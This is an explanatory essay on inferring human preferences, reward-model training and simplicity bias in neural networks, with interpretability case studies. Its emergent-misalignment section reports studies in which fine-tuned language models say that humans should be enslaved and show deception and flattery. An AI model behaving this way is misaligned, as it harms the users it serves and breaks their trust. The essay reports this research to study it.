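Programs that infer preferences often assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they usually choose better options but sometimes don't. The probability of choosing option a is

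P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / Σ e^(βV(b))

where V(a) is the value of a to the person and the sum runs over every available option b. The standard model of the slot-machine game has the same form, with 1/η in place of β, so choices become less random as β rises.

Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. The formula gives β(V(A) − V(B)) = ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. A is therefore worth 1 more than B if β is 1, or 2 more if β is 0.5. But suppose β is 1 and habit adds 1.5 to A's score, whatever A is worth. Then V(A) − V(B) + 1.5 = 1, so V(A) − V(B) = −0.5 and the person actually prefers B.

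All three explanations fit the 73% exactly, and watching the same choice another thousand times wouldn't distinguish them. Ignoring the habit is a more serious error than getting β wrong, because it reverses the inferred ranking of the person's courses of action. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a wrong β never changes this ranking, because it only multiplies all the values by the same number. This assumes that β is the same for every choice, which may not hold for someone who is careful about large decisions and careless about small ones.

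If the habit is to press the left-hand button, an experimenter can detect it by swapping the buttons. The person would then pick A only 12% of the time, whereas someone who preferred A would still pick it 73% of the time. If the habit is to pick A itself, as with a familiar brand, swapping the buttons won't reveal it. Someone also has to judge whether brand loyalty is an error or part of what the person wants.

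### Why simplicity doesn't separate goals from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem remains even if an observer can predict everything a person would do, so better predictors than Centaur or CORE would not solve it.

The model of a person has two parts. The *reward function*, R, gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The *planner*, p, turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour in every possible situation is their *policy*, π, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R, a task known as *inverse reinforcement learning*.

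Without assumptions about how a person's planner turns a reward function into behaviour, every reward function fits what the person does, because the planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour anyway. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits their behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The usual remedy for this kind of problem is to prefer simple explanations, as Sally did with the bus. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here, because at least three absurd explanations are also very simple:

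- The person wants nothing. R is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. R is 1 for the action in π and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the highest reward.
- The person is perfectly irrational and hates everything they do. R is −1 for the action in π and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the lowest reward.

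To see why these are simple, compare their Kolmogorov complexity, K. Running p on R produces π, so a program for any pair that fits is almost a program for π:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a few bits

Each absurd pair takes only a few lines of code to build from π:

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + a few bits

An absurd pair can therefore be only slightly longer than any other pair that fits, including the true one. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't solve the problem, because the pair in which the person wants nothing takes about as long to run as π itself.

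One can also reverse the true pair by multiplying every reward by −1 and making the planner treat low rewards as it used to treat high ones. The behaviour doesn't change, and a program that finds the smallest number is the same length as one that finds the largest. A machine that adopted this pair would work against everything the person wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate such a reversal with a poker game. Alice has a full house of kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He has been playing confidently, but she calls. Perhaps she wants to win the money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call.

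### Might the true explanation still be the shortest?

None of this proves that Occam's razor would choose a wrong pair. If the true pair is the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, the three absurd pairs will be a little longer, and a small difference can be enough to favour the true pair. In Solomonoff's formula, a program that is 20 bits shorter gets about a million times the weight.

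Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the true pair to be considerably longer than the shortest one, which they only conjecture. They argue that a true pair has to specify the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from errors despite centuries of trying.

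These arguments are much weaker than the proof. Biases affect behaviour, so even the shortest program for π has to reproduce them. Similar arguments would count against physics, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. One could divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, for example by treating the whole history as a law, and physicists haven't found the complete laws either.

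The conclusion still seems right for preferences. The reversed pair is about as short as the true one, however short the true one is. The shortest program for a person's behaviour also may not divide into a reward function and a planner. It might have many parts, and someone would have to decide which are goals and which are mistakes. Physicists can test a proposed law by its predictions, but that test doesn't help here because every candidate predicts the person's behaviour perfectly.

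### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless, but they say it requires *normative assumptions* about what counts as a goal or an error. No observation of behaviour can supply these assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

In the example of A and B, a little extra knowledge is enough to separate preference from habit. Suppose an experimenter pays the same amount for either option and the person still picks A 82% of the time. If they care only about money in this test, habit must be adding 1.5 to A's score, because 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82. If the habit is just as strong without the money, the original 73% means they prefer B by 0.5. Both conditions are assumptions about the person that their choices between A and B can't confirm.

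*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two broader approaches: adding known biases to the model by hand, and learning the planner from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning biases from behaviour on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

Adding the right bias to the model by hand can help a great deal. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a walker who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a better one is beyond that range. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers that the distant reward can't be much better, while one that allows for short-sightedness avoids this mistake.

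One could also look inside the person's head. If Alice decided to call by calculating the odds from the cards, she probably wanted the money. *Figuring out what Alice wants* takes this approach and looks for components of preferences in the brain, because a definition based only on behaviour won't work. Neuroscientists would still need to know what each pattern of activity stands for. They would also need people to help classify the patterns, if *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* is right that no simple definition can distinguish a bias from a preference without some connection to human judgement.

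### How much a small error matters

Any model of a person will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a fairly hopeful answer, but first they prove a discouraging result. When actions can vary continuously, they can always construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward the program gets badly wrong. They do this by changing the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions that the program observed.

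They think real people are unlikely to be like this. Under a further condition, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the assumed behaviour is from the person's actual behaviour, and c is larger when behaviour depends more strongly on the reward. Reducing D to a hundredth of its value therefore reduces the limit on the typical error to a tenth. The condition roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch. Hong and colleagues admit that it fails in some simple navigation problems.

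The earlier example with the habit is consistent with this result, because the model there was badly wrong. For someone who prefers B by 0.5, a Boltzmann model without the habit predicts they will pick A 38% of the time, but they pick it 73% of the time. The observer can't see this gap, because the program adjusts the values until the model fits.

Hong and colleagues tested their hopeful result with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events. They then tested it with 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The program had to infer the position of the landing pad from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The program's estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed the assumed pilot from a nearly perfect one to one that imitated the players. This is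 encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number.

Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred reward ranks all courses of action correctly. They prove that the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5 if a program assumes even a slightly wrong *discount factor*, the number by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward.

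Large rewards that cancel out show how this can happen. Suppose someone's reward is 990 for going to the office, −10 for each further day there and −1,000 for going home. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, going to the office and staying forever is worth

990 − 10 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 990 − 990 = 0

A round trip is also worth zero, so the person behaves as if they didn't care about the office. With a discount factor of 0.98, going and staying is worth 500. So a program that wrongly assumes 0.99 could watch someone who doesn't care about the office and infer these rewards. At the person's true factor of 0.98, the same rewards would make the office very attractive. With larger rewards, a smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for programs that are slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

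The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is usually false. In the tests with one unknown number, the candidates didn't include rewards like those for the office. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance might make inference more reliable, provided that the true reward function isn't excluded. A simpler model of what people could want therefore makes the answer more stable, but it can also rule out the right answer.

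### Language models trained on preferences

Developers face the same problem when they train language models on human judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns a score r for each response so that

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a β of 1. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

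In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what the scores mean when people's choices don't follow this formula. Training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to those choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that such cycles can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. If each pair appears equally often in the training data, the reward model gives all three the same score. But if hardly anyone compares A with C, A gets the highest score, and the model predicts that 84% of people will prefer A to C, when only 30% do. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developers show people, even when people's preferences stay the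 same.

Comparing responses in pairs can also hide disagreement among raters. If half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, the raters split evenly on every pair, as they would if everyone tossed a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify such groups and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. In this example, full rankings would show only two of the six possible orders. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many people's comparisons doesn't produce a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on how the developers combine them.

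A comparison between two responses doesn't record why someone preferred one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that reward models therefore tend to pick up superficial features that correlate with people's choices. For example, if the better answers in the data are usually longer, the reward model may learn to give answers higher scores for being long.

Even a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the scores measure what people want. Some developers create artificial comparisons by having one program write the "good" responses and another write the "bad" ones. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two programs work independently, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the results exactly. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often the "good" program writes it to how often the "bad" one does. A response that the "good" program writes three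 times as often scores ln 3, or about 1.1, regardless of what people think of it.

Training on comparisons can also damage knowledge that a model had before. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studies language models that predict what will happen in a situation. In one of its calculations, an average of 37.9 percentage points of probability ends up on outcomes that the situation never produces. A score for how an outcome tends to do in comparisons differs from the probability that it will happen, so someone who treats the score as a probability may act on a risk that doesn't exist.

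## Does a preference for simplicity help neural networks beyond their training data?

A preference for short explanations can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes, but it may be more useful to neural networks. The solutions that fit a network's training data usually make different predictions about new cases, so preferring simple solutions can make its predictions more accurate. Many researchers think networks generalise so well because they have a strong bias towards simplicity. The evidence for this is good when new cases come from the same source as the training data, but the same bias can lead a network to the wrong solution for cases from elsewhere.

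### More parameters than data

A ninth-degree polynomial can pass through any ten points and then miss the next one badly. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks with millions of parameters can similarly memorise 50,000 training photographs with random labels, so their design doesn't prevent overfitting. Yet the same kinds of network recognised new photographs well when they learned from the correct labels, although the polynomial example suggests that they should have predicted badly.

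Polynomials can be just as puzzling as neural networks. *Excess Capacity Learning* (Dubova and Sloman, 2023) shows three polynomials fitted to the same 20 noisy readings from the curve y = x − 0.5x³. The first, a straight line, misses the curve's bends. The second, of degree 20, passes through every reading but swings wildly between them. The third, of degree 1,000, also passes through every reading but roughly follows the true curve.

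As a model gains parameters, its error on new cases first falls, then rises to a peak near the point where the model can only just fit all its training data, and then falls again. This pattern is called *double descent*. Suppose a model has to predict the true temperature from the readings of inaccurate thermometers. With 20 days of data and 20 thermometers, only one set of weights fits every day exactly, and it usually contains large positive and negative numbers that magnify the thermometers' errors on new days. With 1,000 thermometers, infinitely many sets of weights fit. The usual fitting method picks the set with the smallest weights, which spreads the prediction over all the thermometers, so most of their errors cancel out.

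More data can therefore make predictions worse before it makes them better. A model with 1,000 parameters may do better with 200 training examples than with 1,000, because 1,000 examples put it at the peak in test error.

Double descent became famous in 2019, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back to at least 1989 and notes that it also occurs in linear models. A model with more parameters than data points can still generalise well, provided that something steers it towards a good solution.

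### Most random networks are simple

Part of a neural network's preference for simplicity may come from the way its parameters determine its behaviour. For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to assign an output to each of the four possible inputs. If w₁, w₂ and b are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the unit gives the same output for all four inputs 55% of the time. If all 16 functions were equally likely, this would happen only 12.5% of the time. The four outputs tend to agree because b affects all of them.

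*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) did the same with a network of seven yes-or-no inputs and two layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible lists. The network can produce almost all of them. The researchers drew random parameters up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw gave. They measured a function's complexity by how much Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method, shortened its list of answers.

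If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. In fact, some came up again and again, and all the common ones were simple. The probability of a function f stayed below a limit of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the measured complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. A formula that fitted the results gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can show only about ten of these directly.

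Random draws are different from training, and some property other than the bias towards simple functions might explain networks' success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the strength of the bias in a ten-layer network. The bias is weaker when the network's random starting weights are larger. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64.

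Networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors than those with the weak one when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Mingard and colleagues also considered a learner with no bias, which picks at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, and found that it did no better than tossing a coin.

Even the weakly biased network made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Roughly 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits, so there are about a thousand functions of 10 bits and a million of 20 bits. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two groups are equally likely overall. The strongly biased network was close to this case. If each function's probability is instead proportional to 2^(−K/2), the 20-bit group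 is 32 times as likely as the 10-bit group, and the 100-bit group is about 35 trillion times as likely. The training data then have to rule out an enormous number of complex functions.

This is better evidence than the random draws alone, because the researchers changed the bias and the errors changed with it. They saw a similar pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs, though they couldn't measure the probabilities as fully for those. They say that simplicity is only one of many biases that networks probably have, and that much of the progress in models like GPT-4 likely comes from other biases.

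### Old theory and no free lunch

Wilson thinks none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. One long-standing result applies to any network that someone can describe in K bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose n is 50,000 and δ is 5%. If a network takes 1,000 bits to describe, its error rate on new cases is at most 8.3 percentage points above its error rate in training. If it has a million parameters and each takes 32 bits, the formula gives a limit of about 1,500 percentage points, which is useless. But a trained network often compresses to a much smaller size than its list of parameters. For one network with millions of parameters, Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% errors on CIFAR-10, a standard set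 of small photographs.

After training, larger networks often compress to a smaller size than smaller networks do, so the guarantee can improve as a network grows. Wilson calls the reason for this a "fascinating open question". The old theory therefore explains why a compressible network generalises, but not why training finds one. The experiments with random parameters help explain why it does.

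Neither explanation would work if every possible target function were equally likely. In that case, according to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, all learners do equally well on average on inputs they haven't seen. This is because for every function that gives 1 on an unseen input, another agrees with it everywhere else and gives 0. Mingard's strongly biased, weakly biased and unbiased learners would all have the same average performance on those inputs.

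However, nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ functions in that average look like records of coin tosses, which people rarely need to predict. The theorem shows that logic alone can't justify a preference for simplicity, but it doesn't show that the preference is bad in our world. Wilson argues that real data and trained networks both tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, which would explain why one kind of network can do well on so many problems.

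### When the simplest pattern is a shortcut

Wilson's guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the training data, and it can be just as strong for a network that has learned the wrong thing.

In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues made images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. A network could classify the images perfectly from either half, but digits are simpler to tell apart than vehicles. When the researchers scrambled the digits after training, the networks did no better than chance, while scrambling the vehicles made almost no difference. The networks had ignored the vehicles, although they could learn to recognise them when the digits didn't help.

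A rule about digits is shorter than a rule about vehicles, so it has a stronger generalisation guarantee. That guarantee holds as long as every 0 is paired with a car.

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found a similar problem in language in 2020. They further trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and in some random starting weights. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to catch models that answer "yes" whenever two sentences share the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

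Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, called this problem *underspecification*. Different solutions can do equally well on the training data and the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers found this in networks that read medical images and records, among others, and also illustrated it with epidemics. Suppose each infected person infects 0.3 others a day at first and has a recovery rate of 0.1 a day. Early cases would grow by about 22% a day, just as they would if the two rates were 0.5 and 0.3. But in a standard model, 30% of the population would be infected at the peak with the first pair of rates and only 9% with the second, so the peak can't be predicted from early case counts alone.

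These experiments used old, small models, and later language models did better on McCoy's kind of test. In 2020, Lifu Tu and colleagues traced much of the improvement from pretraining to a small number of counterexamples in the training data, from which the better models could generalise. When counterexamples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. This suggests that better models need fewer counterexamples to learn which pattern matters, but still need some. Shah's networks saw no counterexamples, because the digits and vehicles always matched.

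*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends suspicion of simple solutions to hard problems. The paper uses a small network to detect shortcuts, on the reasoning that if a small network can solve a problem that has defeated engineers for decades, it has probably found a superficial pattern. This seems sensible for recognising objects in photographs, but it would have been bad advice for astronomers before Newton, because planetary motion did have a simple explanation.

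*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) compared image models with weaker and stronger preferences for simplicity, including on unfamiliar and corrupted images. The strength that worked best seemed to depend on the task.

### Emergent misalignment

A simple solution can also generalise much further than anyone intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* language models, or trained them further, on examples of insecure computer code. The models began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in music.

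Simplicity bias may explain why a model fine-tuned to give harmful answers about code also gives them on other subjects. "Give harmful answers" is a shorter rule than "give harmful answers about code and helpful ones about everything else". Both fit the fine-tuning data, which contain only code, so a learner that prefers short rules would choose the broad one. But this compares the lengths of the rules in English, and the narrow rule might not be longer inside a model that already treats code differently from conversation.

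Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that Anna Soligo and colleagues had earlier found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues then tried to find a narrow solution. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one that fitted the financial data better also behaved better on other questions. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they asked the models more questions.

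This failed search is modest evidence that the broad solution is easier to reach, but the researchers varied little besides the step sizes, and they say all the runs may have ended up at the same solution. Being easy to reach in training also isn't the same as having a short description, although the two may be related.

Other results count against a single broad rule. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure the distance between each of 822 questions and the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 (−1 would mean harmfulness always fell as distance grew), compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

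The correlation of −0.73 probably makes individual answers look more predictable than they are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. But many other layers showed the same trend. When the researchers instead told the original models to act evil, they found no consistent trend with distance, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to do the same thing as that instruction.

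Li and colleagues also rewrote the fine-tuning data in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into computer code with the same content, which cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. They tested a claim that models misaligned by different datasets share one internal "misalignment direction", a pattern of activity that researchers can remove. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing from the same model the direction found in a model fine-tuned on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

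Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found a similar variety in behaviour. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on questions outside each dataset's subject. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different mixtures of these behaviours. If every dataset taught the same short rule, the mixtures should be more alike, at least within the same model. However, they ran each combination only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

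Some researchers think fine-tuning mainly damages what a model learned earlier. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes the model's alignment, meaning its trained tendency to be helpful and avoid harm. One of Zhang's results fits this view. When the team fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. A rule like "give harmful answers" doesn't explain well why the upvoted answers had this effect.

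The effect is also sensitive to superficial features of the data, such as the length of answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. When the safe and risky answers were similar in length, the model became misaligned again in the second risky round. When the safe answers were much longer, about 40 of them had seemed to restore good behaviour that lasted through that round. The researchers reproduced the original misalignment, so their result casts more doubt on the quick fix than on the effect itself.

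Domingues and colleagues say the cause "remains contested", partly because each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods. There is strong evidence that narrow training often has broad effects, but much weaker evidence that this happens because the broad solution is simpler. The influence of distance and format suggests that models also rely heavily on how closely new inputs resemble their training examples.

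### Do people have more capacity than they need?

Many theories in psychology assume that people prefer simple explanations because their minds have limited capacity. Dubova and Sloman propose that people may often learn with more capacity than a task requires, like the polynomial of degree 1,000.

Such a learner can remember every example and still pick up the general pattern, and people often seem to do both. They respond faster and more accurately to items they have seen before. They are also unusually good at classifying an average member of a category, even if they have never seen it. People shown a grey banana see it as slightly yellow.

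People don't always choose the simplest explanation either. When asked for the rule that separates two groups of objects, they often give one that is more complicated than necessary. When explaining events in realistic stories, adults have preferred several causes even when one was enough. Dubova and Sloman's most extreme example is the conspiracy theory, in which people try to account for every detail.

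There is also plenty of evidence against this view. In simpler experiments, both adults and preschool children preferred explanations with fewer causes. People shown several curves through the same points often ranked simple ones above the more complex curve that had generated the data. People also forget a great deal, and their senses discard much of the information they receive. Other theories can explain the mixture of memory and general patterns by proposing a separate system for each. Dubova and Sloman accept that excess capacity can't explain everything and suggest that the brain may compress information at some stages and expand it at others.

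Some limited evidence suggests that excess capacity makes extrapolation worse, so excess capacity may not explain how people cope with truly new situations. Even if people do learn with excess capacity, their minds could have a fairly short description, since large networks often compress better than small ones.

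## Do trained networks find the law or many local rules?

A network biased towards simple solutions won't necessarily find the simplest one. Researchers can check whether it has by using data produced by a known law, such as planetary motion or arithmetic, where the rules can be written in one line. Networks have learned a compact rule in some of these tests and a large collection of partial rules in others.

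### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded each system as a list of positions either a week or six months apart. The simulations included the sun's pull on each planet but not the planets' pull on one another. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of data to predict each position from the earlier ones.

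The model predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its typical error one step ahead was about 1/80 of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

Someone who fitted an ellipse to each orbit could predict just as well without using Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed the *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a network extrapolates when it learns a new task from a few examples:

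1. The researchers choose a theory to test for and list the facts that make up its *state*. For Newton's theory, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of those numbers, and calculate it for 100 examples.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on the examples and use it to predict the quantity for other orbits.
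4. They repeat this with 100 invented quantities, starting from the original network each time.
5. They check whether orbits with similar states get similar predictions. For comparison, they do the same with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state.

The orbit transformer did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

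Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r². Its predictions were poor even for our own solar system. To find out what rule the predictions followed, the researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of solar systems and took five samples of its predictions. They then used *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data, on each sample.

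The program returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance and never varies by more than a factor of two. In these solar systems, distance alone can change the true force about 20,000-fold. When the program was run on the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law for all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A safer conclusion is that its predictions don't follow any single short formula. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and when numbers have no simple pattern, a search like this returns whichever formula happens to fit each sample.

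The oracle also had the advantage of being given the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a network given only positions can't infer it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

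In a small test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received orbits with a few of the forces filled in and had to supply the rest, without being told what the numbers represented. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text must have contained Newton's law many times. The test is too small and too old to be much evidence about current models.

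A result from the board game Othello suggests that the probe may be too strict. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. Yet when both learned to judge which player had more tiles on the board, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%, so it had evidently learned something useful about the board from the games.

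What such networks learn seems to depend on what their task requires. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with the same legal next moves as the real one.

### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit transformer's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. The network started with no information about which bins were neighbours, and it learned only a rough map. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the network's representation of the bins, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network can't apply an inverse-square law if it can't measure distances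 accurately. In smaller experiments, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of bins doubled.

Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up as the network used its own predictions to predict further ahead, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network better at correcting such errors, and it then predicted better than a version given binned coordinates.

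However, the network still didn't represent forces very precisely when it could use the last 100 positions. Liu and colleagues could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. This resembles Kepler's approach, which described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. When the network could use only the last two positions, the R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

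Newton's laws explain why this restriction matters. If a planet is at r now and was at r′ one step ago, its next position is approximately

2r − r′ + aΔt²

where a is its acceleration and Δt is the length of a step. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit is at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.98, −0.20). A straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20). In the units Liu and colleagues used, its acceleration is (−1, 0) and a step is 0.2, so the last term moves it 0.04 towards the sun. That puts it at (0.98, 0.20), which is back on the circle. A network that sees only two positions has to make this correction to predict accurately, and the correction is proportional to the force.

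The design therefore supplied much of the law. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. The network still had to learn how the pull changes with distance and direction, but not how it depends on mass, because every orbit in these data had the same sun. Liu and colleagues also looked for forces only inside the network, and didn't repeat the inductive bias probe or test the network on new kinds of motion.

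The version that used 100 positions predicted better because it was less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represented force less precisely. That network's ellipses are also a compact description, but they would not help predict the motion of three stars of similar mass.

### A network that found a rule

The best-known case of a network finding a compact rule involves *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

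A network trained on a set of sums soon memorised them but did badly on other sums. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed generalisation, called *grokking*, in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network does the sums. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

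cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° · cos 150° − sin 270° · sin 150° = 0.5

A similar formula gives a sine of 0.87. The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(60° − 30°c). The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are about 3.2° apart, so the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 and a little noise could change the result. The network avoids this by using five clocks at once, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far per hour. The right answer scores 1 on every clock, while the wrong answers that score close to 1 differ from clock to clock. If all five clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the best wrong answer scores 2.6.

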